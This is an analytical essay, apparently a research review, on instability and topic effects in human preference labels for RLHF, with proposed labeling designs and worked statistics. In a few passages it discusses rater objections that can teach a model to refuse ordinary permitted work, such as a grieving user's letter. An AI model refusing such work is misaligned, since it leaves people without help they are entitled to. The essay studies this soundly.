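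Raters who can't judge an agent's choices will probably rely more on the results, which is often reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is useful evidence when you don't know what the decision-maker knew. If an agent's program crashes, the crash may reveal a mistake that the rater missed in several hundred lines of code. Telling raters to ignore results could then make their labels worse. Outcome bias is a problem only for the part of a result unrelated to how well the agent worked, and nobody can calculate that part in a real task.

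The grid-world findings are better evidence that a form can change what people judge than evidence for any particular wording. The clips lasted three moves, and the games contained nothing as upsetting as a death, so the findings don't show how a reaction to the subject would combine with a reaction to the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models on longer tasks, but they tested them only in grid worlds. They also suggest deliberately collecting judgments of both decisions and results. For example, an agent would benefit from learning both that winning a lottery is better than losing it and that buying the ticket was a bad decision even if it wins.

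## How much of a label reflects neither the topic nor the response?

A substantial part of a label probably reflects neither the topic nor the response, although few studies have measured this directly. If a person sees the same prompt and responses again and gives a different label, neither the topic nor the responses can explain the change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people compared pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They favored the same response only 68% of the time. When there are few labels per prompt, a researcher can easily mistake this instability for a topic effect.

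### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were often barely related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, later researchers suggested that people without an opinion give such answers, called *non-attitudes*, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

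The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often work out a preference only when somebody asks for it. Such a *constructed preference* depends on what happens to come to mind and how the question is put. In a 1971 experiment by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down.

On Monday, a rater might think mostly about the tact of the careful letter to the driver and give it a 6. On Thursday, the same rater might worry about the court case and give it a 4. Both scores are sincere and, unlike a non-attitude, contain some information about the letter, but neither reflects a fixed preference.

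Raters can give stable answers and still be judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own labels every time, so asking the question again would not reveal the difference.

### How instability can look like a topic effect

Suppose Dana doesn't mind reading about deaths, but her score for any given letter varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If she scores one letter to the driver and one equally good letter to the landlord, the scores will differ by at least three points, the size of the topic effect in her original scores, about 16% of the time.

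Scoring two drafts for each prompt reduces the figure to about 5% if her scores vary independently, but they may not. If she reads both drafts to the driver on a bad afternoon, the scores fall together, which looks exactly like a reaction to the subject.

More raters will average out chance gaps, but not every effect of instability. Suppose everybody gives the careful landlord letter a 6 and the careless one a 2. Half of the raters score the driver letters the same way, while the other half don't know what a good letter would be and pick scores at random, averaging 4. The careful driver letter then averages 5 and the careless one 3. If the developer collects ratings only for good drafts, the subject seems to lower the score by a point, although nobody disliked it. With ratings of both drafts, the developer would instead see that the gap between them had shrunk from four points to two.

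### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable labels in PRISM, where people scored models' answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored the same answer, by the same model to the same message, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. In the most extreme case, a person wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and the person scored this identical exchange 10, 50 and 100.

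The researchers sorted the 44 pairs into four classes:

| Class | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A model repeated the user's message word for word and scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A model agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person and scored 63 and 85 |

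The researchers assigned the classes using their own judgment. They called a pair a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores, and all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into that class. Content was one of the things they used to assign the classes, so much of the close match between content and class results from how they assigned them. They nevertheless treat the match as evidence that the classes are meaningful.

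The same greeting may also have received different scores because Kirk and colleagues had people rate several answers side by side in PRISM. It could have been the best answer on one screen and the worst on another. Its score would still be unreliable as an absolute rating, but the person might have had a consistent view of which greetings were better.

Some of the 44 pairs may have been rated at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model at each turn, and a model can produce the same answer twice. Several of the examples, such as a reply to someone's thanks for investment advice, seem to come from later in a conversation. If a person gave different scores to two identical answers on one screen, that shows careless or imprecise rating, not a change of mind over time.

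The 44 pairs also can't show how common instability is, because the search kept only scores that were far apart. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how often non-attitudes occur among consistent ratings. Three scores for one greeting make three pairs, so a single person may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

An appendix reports a much higher rate, with 55% of about 44,000 similar pairs in PRISM differing by 15 points or more. These can't all be repeat ratings of the same answer, because the search for repeat ratings started from only 136 pairs with gaps that large. Most were probably different answers to the same message, which people had good reason to score differently.

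The 15-point threshold is also debatable. Fifteen points on a 100-point slider is about one step on a 7-point scale. The researchers justify the threshold as larger than ordinary noise because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. But if those shifts follow a bell curve, about a third of them will be larger than one standard deviation even if they are all noise.

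### Two ways to ask about a reactor

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100 without seeing any responses. Li and colleagues chose this design because judgments of prompts don't depend on any particular model, and because safety filters usually screen prompts.

No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. Across those three, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The pairs behaved very differently, however:

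| Subject of the pair | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these differences to the wording. That is reasonable for the reactor requests, where the average fell by 15 points and one person gave the first version 100 and the second 0. But the second version asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which a reader might take for an engineering goal, so some people may not see the two requests as equivalent.

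For the app, the average scores were almost equal across wordings. The wording may have raised some people's scores and lowered others', or people may have been unsure and might have changed their scores just as much if the wording had stayed the same. The data can't show which, because no question was repeated word for word.

In the other four pairs, a single researcher judged one prompt to be worse than the other. About 8% of ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, but only 6 to a more graphic version. The researcher's principles, such as treating more graphic requests as more harmful, are sensible but open to dispute.

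A follow-up survey of 15 people adds little. They rated two pairs of equivalent prompts, and the average scores within a pair differed by 17.7 points on average, though the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Yet only two participants (about 13%) reportedly changed any score by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile because the averages would normally shift that much only if more than two people changed their scores by a large amount.

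Participants in PluriHarms didn't judge responses, so its results can't show how raters judge a model's behavior. A rater who finds a request about a reactor alarming may still score both a refusal and a set of instructions correctly. But the results suggest that reactions to a subject can be unstable. If so, the effect of a topic may vary with the wording of the request or the day on which someone rates it.

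### Who counts as inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" has a special meaning here, because the raters had no chance to change their answers. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance of the same person's scores in random sets of prompts

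A value near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as they do among unrelated prompts. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or missing preferences, but PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts that range from harmless to very harmful. Suppose one self-harm prompt asks which household objects are dangerous, in order to avoid them, and another plainly seeks to cause injury. A rater who scores them 20 and 90 varies more within the theme than one who scores both 90, but seems to have read the prompts more carefully.

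You would therefore expect low inconsistency from people who judge a prompt by its theme. Judging by theme is very close to a topic effect, and it could also help explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. People who react strongly to any mention of self-harm will give high scores to the mild prompts as well. Ghafouri and colleagues instead conclude that ordinary averaging gives too much weight to unstable, permissive judgments, and the data fit either explanation.

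The 18.6% also seems too high. The researchers got their verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters and counting a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure may be the sum of the two, since 28 is 18.7% of 150.

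Using any random half of the raters would probably have changed some verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many. Li and colleagues also aimed to put 64% of the prompts in the middle three of 11 levels of harm, where a few votes can change the majority. Ordinary safety data contain more clear-cut cases. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

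### Inattention and ordinary noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the raters weren't just careless. They say that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, that the remaining raters scored clear-cut prompts sensibly, and that inattention shouldn't affect only the reworded pairs. The Goldman Sachs pair gives them some support, because random clicking should have affected it as much as the other two pairs. But a tired rater can see at a glance that a question about a banker's degree is harmless, and may still misread a technical question about boron levels.

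Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise. The Bradley-Terry formula treats each choice as partly random, so if a rater picks one response three times out of four, the reward model learns a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable, but reply that a weak preference can look the same as a mixture of firm preferences and random answers. They add that some errors depend on the wording or layout, so they don't average out. They would welcome noise models that account for these errors.

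With enough raters, the two equivalent questions about the app would get nearly the same score, even if each rater were erratic, but the two equivalent requests about the reactor would still be about 15 points apart.

The researchers also consider the objection that RLHF works well in practice. Its success might mean that bad labels do little harm or that models learn useful patterns despite them. It might also mean that human evaluations of the trained models have the same faults as the training labels and so fail to reveal them.

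### Defending the rejected response

Wu's experiment with swapped responses tested *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has switched your choice. Each of the 50 participants had to explain four choices they hadn't made, each time seeing only the response they had rejected. The response pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

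People pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unreported, and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none. But 34.5% of the explanations drew on the response the person had really chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it even though they didn't report the swap. Another 21% used details from the rejected response, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. AI models did most of this sorting, with a manual check.

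The participants' original choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and roughly 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Wu suggests that many of the labels may be unstable, but people can also disagree because they have different, stable preferences. Wu's participants and Anthropic's crowdworkers may also have answered different questions. For part of the dataset, the crowdworkers picked the more harmful response and the labels treat the other one as preferred, while Wu's participants chose the better one.

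Wu also reversed some HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the problem. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved for the small model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger model at about 33%. When half of the labels were wrong, they contained no information about which response was better. The small model still tended to score longer responses higher, so a reward model trained on noise can still push a language model in a particular direction.

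### Reliability as a ceiling

Repeat labels put a limit on how much any explanation can account for. Suppose that a set of single ratings varies for five separate reasons, and write V for the variance from each. Then

reliability = (V_topic + V_response + V_interaction + V_rater) / (V_topic + V_response + V_interaction + V_rater + V_noise)

V_rater covers stable differences between people, such as generosity or taste, and V_noise covers whatever changes when the same person rates the same item again. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the next, reliability equals the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

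With a correlation of 0.6, 40% of the variance is noise. If the response explains 45%, at most 15% is left for the topic, the interaction and the rater combined. This limit applies only to stable effects. If Dana is upset by the brother's death one afternoon but not the next, the formula counts her reaction to the subject as noise, even though it is real.

For comparisons, the closest thing to a direct measurement is the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which participants twice judged responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They favored the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better. Some of the remaining cases may have been ties rather than reversals, because the form offered "about the same" as an option. The researchers considered the slight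 preferences too inconsistent and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

This small test also helps interpret the earlier comparison of single ratings and pairs, in which the same person favored the same response in both formats 60% of the time. If people match their own choices only 68% of the time within a single format, much of the mismatch between formats could be ordinary inconsistency.

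If two choices on the same pair match 68% of the time, and there are no ties, the best possible predictor would be right between 68% and 80% of the time, depending on how the instability is spread across pairs. If people pick their usual favorite 80% of the time on every pair, two choices match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a predictor that always names the usual favorite is right 80% of the time. If people instead always make the same choice on 36% of pairs and flip a coin on the rest, their choices still match 68% of the time, but no predictor can be right more than 68% of the time.

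Agreement between different people is ambiguous in the same way. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons between research reports, and treats this as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. By the same arithmetic, the bound could be as high as 83%. Prolific predicted at most 66% of HUMAINE votes, which might reflect a similar bound, or its predictors might have missed something.

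The stability of people's judgments depends on what they are judging. When PRISM-X participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, Kirk and colleagues found that both methods gave the same favorite in 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. General views were much more stable. Two years after describing how they wanted an AI model to behave, 92% of participants agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a 5-point scale. These ratings may have been so consistent because similarity is a narrower question than which response is better.

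Averages can be reliable even when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its labels into random halves, estimated people's preferences from each half, and found a reliability of about 0.97 between the two estimates. Repeating a few items for each rater would show how much of the remaining variation is noise. Even a very reliable average can contain a topic effect, because averaging removes only the reactions that differ from one label to the next.

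## When should a rater's reaction to the subject count?

A rater's reaction to the subject should count when it expresses a view about how an AI model should treat that subject and the developer wants to learn such views. Suppose the woman asked for a letter to the driver in her dead brother's voice. Some people would say that no AI model should write this, and they would prefer a refusal to even the best draft. If the developer wants to know how people think AI models should behave, those votes are correct labels, and changing them would discard the views the developer wanted to learn.

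Dana's low scores don't reflect any such view, and they cancel out in comparisons anyway. The disagreement is mostly about objections like Ruth's, which can teach a model to refuse too much.

### An error, a clue or a vote

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely explain why a rater's judgment should change a model, and describes three possible reasons. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the public.

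Under the extension model, raters should answer as the designers would. If the company wants its model to help with painful letters, Ruth's vote against the careful draft is an error, even if every other rater agrees with her. If the company has decided that its model shouldn't help people contact those who harmed their families, Marcus is wrong instead.

Ruth's objection is useful as evidence about a fact only if she is more likely to object when the fact is true. Suppose the question is whether sending the letter would hurt the woman, and one such letter in ten does. If Ruth objects to 90% of the harmful letters and 30% of the harmless ones, her objection raises the probability of harm from 10% to 25%. If she objects to 90% of both because she recoils from any violent death, the probability stays at 10%, so her objection is sincere but useless as evidence. Someone who has worked with victims'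 families might be much better at telling harmful letters from harmless ones, and Coyne recommends choosing raters for their expertise when the question is difficult.

Ruth's reasons matter less if the developer wants to know what the public thinks. Her objection then counts as one answer in a poll, even if she can't defend it. But a poll needs a suitable sample. Even if OpenAI had drawn InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors at random from the public, their answers to a question that splits people evenly would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Coyne also advises developers to keep the percentage who objected instead of reducing it to a majority verdict, since the disagreement is part of what they are trying to measure.

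The objection is a vote only under the authority model. Unlike evidence, which gives designers a reason to believe something, a vote gives them a reason to act even if they think the voters are mistaken. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. The raters must be a random or representative group, and the company probably has to consent to their authority. Ruth, as an ordinary contractor, meets neither condition. If she sat on a randomly chosen panel whose decisions the company had agreed to follow, her objection would count as much as Marcus's approval.

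Coyne would choose among these models by asking what makes an answer right. Judging whether a medication dosage is correct requires evidence about facts, while judging whether it is offensive to repeat words from popular songs requires evidence about community standards. When reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, either extension or authority can be appropriate. Coyne leaves the model's tone mostly to its designers, since it is their product, but gives the public authority over whether the model should refuse politically controversial questions, such as who won the 2020 US election. Coyne accepts that the election question has a factual answer, but refusing to give it still raises an issue of democratic legitimacy.

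So labels should sometimes record a preference for refusal that is based on the subject. This argument applies less well to the letter to the driver than to the election. People may disagree about the letter just as persistently, but the result mostly affects the woman and the driver, and it isn't obvious that a panel of strangers should decide whether she gets help with her private correspondence.

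### Whom OpenAI chose, and what it told them

Whether Ruth's vote reaches the training data depends on how a company picks its raters. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to turn down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the researchers liked the careful letter, this screening would have worked against people like Ruth. Anthropic didn't filter its crowdworkers by agreement, so Ruth could well have stayed in its pool. Coyne classes Anthropic's early work as evidence partly because it lacked this filter.

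Ouyang and colleagues also looked for contractors who readily noticed sensitive content, which they defined as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings. They tested candidates on both sensitive prompts and sensitive responses, and asked them which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable judging. This screening might favor people who react strongly to a subject. It might instead favor people who can handle the subject calmly, since the researchers also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts.

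Coyne considers the question about groups a minor inconsistency, because a company that wants raters to copy its judgment shouldn't need their outside knowledge. That seems a little harsh, because Coyne allows elsewhere that designers may want raters to follow a standard beyond the designers' opinions, and OpenAI could reasonably have wanted raters who recognize insults that its researchers would miss.

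D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, examined OpenAI's technical reports, product documentation and system cards (documents that describe a model and its testing) from 2017 onward. They argue that collecting preferences is a form of both survey research, because it gathers and combines people's judgments, and content moderation, because it determines what a model may write. They find that developers tell raters in advance what good behavior is, then filter out disagreements or reduce them to one answer.

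D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current practice falls short of the standards of survey research on whether the questions measure what they should, which population the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. Viewed as content moderation, the practice embeds rules so deeply in the model that outsiders can hardly scrutinize them.

These two descriptions imply opposite treatment of Ruth. A pollster who drops her answer because it is unwelcome spoils the poll, but a moderator who removes a post that the rules allow has made a mistake, however strongly they feel about it. A company that screens and instructs its raters like moderators therefore can't present their labels as the public's preferences. Coyne warns that presenting them this way could make a company look less responsible for its model's behavior than it is. OpenAI avoided this in the InstructGPT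 paper by stating whose preferences it had used.

OpenAI's private instructions may have been clearer than the documents it published. But that uncertainty supports another of D'Alonzo and colleagues' conclusions, that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a model reflects.

### People who know they are training an AI

Some raters may already be using their ratings to say how an AI should behave instead of reporting what they like. The main evidence comes from *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), which used the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants played 24 rounds as the second player, half with a partner labeled as a person and half with one labeled as an AI. The offers ranged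 from $1 to $6, and those of $3 or less counted as unfair.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told another 103 nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, by about 0.4 standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistics. The two groups treated fair offers alike.

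People might have been trying to get better offers in the later session. In the second experiment, the researchers told 127 people that they would face the AI themselves, told 107 that only other participants would, and told a control group of 101 nothing. The first two groups both rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and didn't differ significantly from each other.

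This generosity cost people little, though. The bonus was 5% of a person's winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents. People might be less principled with more at stake, but a rater loses nothing by voting against a letter.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments. According to TRIADS, the data science institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, the shift also appeared when no participant would ever face the AI. The training groups in the earlier experiments had seen a webcam icon, which might have made them behave better because they felt watched, but the effect remained without the icon, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. It also remained when people returned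 two or three days later and learned that their choices no longer trained anything, which looks more like habit than a continuing wish to teach.

If raters behave like this, some labels reflect how raters think AI models should behave, which may differ from what they would personally choose. Ruth might privately accept an AI model's help with a letter like this and still vote against it because she knows her vote will train a model. We can't tell from ordinary labels how common this is, because paid raters generally know what their work is for and there is no uninformed group to compare them with.

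A less principled motive could also explain the experiments' results. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool notes that the researchers didn't ask about motives and participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined this by having people train an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants would later make offers to the AI, so by accepting low offers they could gain immediately and again when the lenient AI accepted theirs. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that they were relying more on intuition than on deliberation. The rejections make self-interest an unlikely motive, but the reliance on intuition doesn't show whether participants were following a norm or were momentarily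 irritated, because people can follow a norm without deliberating.

The shift may also depend on whether people read the instructions. In an experiment in Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most didn't read about how the training would use those choices. Those who skipped this information behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read it, those who did may already have cared more about fairness. Still, a rater who skims everything, as Dana does, may not be expressing any norm.

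People seem to hold somewhat different norms for machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were in games like this one. They judged it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than from a human. Yet in the two 2023 experiments, people rejected offers from human and AI partners at about the same rate, so people may not act on the norms they state. None of these studies collected labels for a language model's responses, and deciding what a fair split of $10 is is much easier than deciding when to help a grieving stranger.

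### Does a comparison hide which question the rater answered?

Even if Ruth's view ought to count, comparing two responses may be a poor way to collect it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as having many dimensions that the method reduces to one number, and an objection to the subject is easily lost among them.

Suppose the careful letter beats a refusal in 54% of votes. This could happen because 40% of raters object to any such letter and always choose the refusal, while the rest choose the letter 90% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54). It could also happen if nobody objects but raters find a kind refusal with the name of a support group almost as useful as the letter. The votes are the same in both cases, but the first is a reason to reconsider whether the model should write such letters, and the second only suggests that it should write better ones.

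More comparisons could tell these situations apart. If 40% of raters will never choose the letter, its share of the vote can't rise above 60%, however much the developer improves it. Without objectors, it could approach 100%. So it would be wrong to argue that comparisons can never reveal an objection to the subject. But this test needs a refusal in every pair and some excellent letters. It also shows only how many people object, not why. They might be protecting the woman, guessing at company policy or expressing a principle, and Coyne's three models treat these motives differently.

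The argument is much stronger when both responses comply. Suppose the 40% who object all vote for the careless letter, as Ruth did, and 95% of the others choose the careful one. The careful letter then wins only 57% of the votes. A reward model trained on these votes learns that stock phrases are nearly as good as a thoughtful draft, which hardly anybody believes. It learns nothing about declining, because both letters comply.

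Some forms also collect information about the subject. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) quotes an OpenAI instruction sheet under which labelers marked, among other things, whether the user asked for violent content or moral judgment. A developer could use these marks to check whether raters prefer refusals more often on particular subjects. But a rater who marks a request as violent hasn't said whether the model should help with it.

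Voters in an election don't have to explain their choices, and a defender of comparisons could say the same of raters. Coyne argues that asking people which output they prefer can be a way to let them decide, without treating their answer as evidence of anything. But voters know what they are voting on, while Ruth's form offered her only a choice between two letters, with no way to vote against writing to the driver.

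Raters may also be unable to tell from the instructions what they are deciding. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne thinks leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, their own values or the community's. Coyne gives examples of more specific questions, and Ruth's answers could differ from one to the next. She might say that the careful letter best fits company policy, that most people wouldn't find it offensive, and that the system still shouldn't be able to produce it.

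Coyne recommends collecting different kinds of judgment separately, with raters and instructions suited to each. Somebody would still have to decide how much an objection to the subject should weigh against the quality of the letter. Coyne acknowledges that the designers or the public could make this decision, or that it could be settled by evidence.

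## How could a labeling protocol separate the two?

A labeling protocol could separate judgments of the response from judgments of the subject by showing raters the same kinds of response on different subjects, and by asking random groups of raters different questions about them. Researchers have tried several parts of this protocol on ratings of AI responses, while other parts are only proposals. Nobody seems to have combined them, or to have shown that the resulting labels train a better model.

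### The same kinds of response on different subjects

The most important part is a crossed design, in which every kind of response appears with every kind of subject. Suppose a developer collects 20 neutral requests, such as the letter to the landlord, and 20 distressing ones, such as the letter to the driver. Each request gets a careful response and a careless one, and raters score every response from 0 to 100. The average scores are:

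| Subject | Careful response | Careless response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Distressing | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Responses to neutral requests average 70 and responses to distressing ones average 45, so the topic effect is 25 points. Careful responses average 70 and careless ones average 45, so the response effect is also 25 points. The gap between careful and careless responses grows from 20 points on neutral requests to 30 on distressing ones, an interaction of 10 points. If 10 points on this scale equal one unit in the Bradley-Terry formula, the careful response wins 88% of comparisons on neutral requests and 95% on distressing ones.

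These figures could still reflect the letters rather than the raters' reaction to the subject. The best remedy is to keep the response identical and change only the scenario. For example, two users could ask how to get the police report on a crash, one because of a dented bumper and the other because her brother died. The steps are the same for both. Raters might reasonably want a word of sympathy for the woman whose brother died, so the developer should also test a version of the answer that includes one.

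Zheng and colleagues tried a similar design, but varied users' motives instead of using upsetting subjects. Each participant saw each kind of refusal only once, so nobody could learn to expect a particular reply, and the pairing of refusals with categories of subject varied between participants. Both precautions are worth copying, but each participant's chatbot refused requests with only one kind of motive. A new study should instead choose the scenario and the type of response independently for every item.

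### Allowing for different raters and prompts

A table of averages doesn't show how much the result depends on the particular people and requests in the study. A mixed model does. It writes the score that rater i gives to a response to prompt j as

score = m + αT + βR + γTR + uᵢ + vᵢT + pⱼ + qⱼR + e

where T is ½ for a distressing prompt and −½ for a neutral one, and R is ½ for a careful response and −½ for a careless one. With the averages above, m is 57.5, α is −25, β is 25 and γ is 10. For the careless response to a distressing prompt, for instance, the formula gives 57.5 − 12.5 − 12.5 − 2.5 = 30.

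The terms with subscripts are random effects, which treat the raters and prompts in the study as samples from a larger population. For each rater, uᵢ is general generosity and vᵢ is how far their reaction to distressing subjects differs from the average. Dana's vᵢ would be strongly negative. For each prompt, pⱼ is how far it scores above or below others of its kind, and qⱼ is how far the careful response's lead differs from the usual lead. The residual is e. With enough ratings per person, adding the term wᵢTR could identify raters like Ruth, who prefer the careful response only when the subject is neutral.

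Adding prompts can help more than adding raters. Suppose the standard deviation among prompts of the same kind is 10 points. With 20 prompts of each kind, the choice of prompts alone gives the topic effect a margin of error of about 6 points, however many people rate them. With 80 of each kind, the margin falls to about 3 points.

Differences between raters can also make a result look firmer than it is. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether people prefer text with more of the words that training on human feedback has probably promoted. Participants chose that version in 52.4% of about 4,000 comparisons, which is highly significant if every choice is independent. The study's mixed model also gives a significant result, but its test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard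 errors above 50% and could easily be chance.

Broukhim and colleagues fitted a mixed model to their reading and listening data and found that the effect of the medium averaged only 1.7 points but varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 13. A reaction to upsetting subjects could similarly average close to zero and still change many individual comparisons. Each response also seems to need several raters, because one reader's score in the same data had a reliability of 0.24 (where 1 is perfectly reliable), while the average of about nine readers reached 0.74.

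### Two questions in the same batch of work

A developer can run a split ballot during routine labeling. A random half of the raters answer "Which response handles the request better?" and the others answer "Which conversation do you prefer?", with everything else the same. Raters who get the second question are freer to count their feelings about the subject.

This section is mostly a proposal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that changing the question shifted raters' preferences slightly, but those raters judged an agent's paths through a game. Some real instructions contain wording that would be easy to test. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) reminded raters to "judge the responses, not the prompt". Every group got a reminder like this, so the study can't show whether it worked. A new study could test the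 reminder by leaving it out for a random half of the raters.

Suppose raters answer by moving a slider between the two responses. The number of independent ratings needed for each version of the question is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the smallest shift worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a shift of 5 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 25, or about 251. Detecting a shift of 2.5 points would take four times as many. If the form records only which response won, detecting a change from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 votes per version.

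Ratings from the same person aren't independent, because generous raters tend to be generous throughout. If each rater gives 20 ratings and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of ratings rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The developer needs about 728 ratings per version, from 37 raters.

An overall shift in ratings would show only that the wording matters. To show that the subject matters too, the developer has to check whether the wording shifts ratings more on distressing prompts than on neutral ones. Detecting a 5-point difference between those two shifts takes about 502 independent ratings in each of the four groups, or roughly 2,000 in total instead of 500.

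The same test works for single ratings, where a topic effect doesn't cancel. Half of the raters could score how well the response handled the request, and half could score how good the conversation was. If distressing subjects lower the conversation scores by 25 points but the response scores by only 10, the wording of the question accounts for 15 points of the topic effect.

### A separate question about the request

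A form can also ask labelers directly about the subject. For the letter to the driver, it could ask how upsetting the request is, whether an AI model should help with it, and how well the response handles it. Dana could then report that the death upset her, and Ruth could object to the letter without voting for the careless draft. Safe RLHF collects separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but both are about the response rather than the subject.

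Asking raters about the subject first may influence their answer about the response. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of effect. One group of raters checked responses for specific errors, such as repetition or false statements, and then scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group scored only overall quality. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error.

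Part of that increase probably occurred because the error marks came from the group that checked for errors. That group's overall scores would match its own marks better even if checking had no influence on the scores. Average scores changed by at most 0.13 points for any source of text. The human-written reference answers still fell from third of five to last, but differences this small could be due to chance.

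Randomizing the order of the questions would show more clearly whether asking about the request affects how raters score the response. A third of the raters could see the questions about the request first, a third last, and a third not at all. If the response scores are the same in all three groups, the extra questions don't affect them. If scores for distressing prompts fall only when those questions come first, the developer should put them last.

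Asking about the request last has a drawback too, because a rater who has just read a good letter may judge the request for it more favorably. To avoid this influence, the developer could ask people who never see a response to judge the request, as in the PluriHarms data that Ghafouri and colleagues used.

### Errors of a known size

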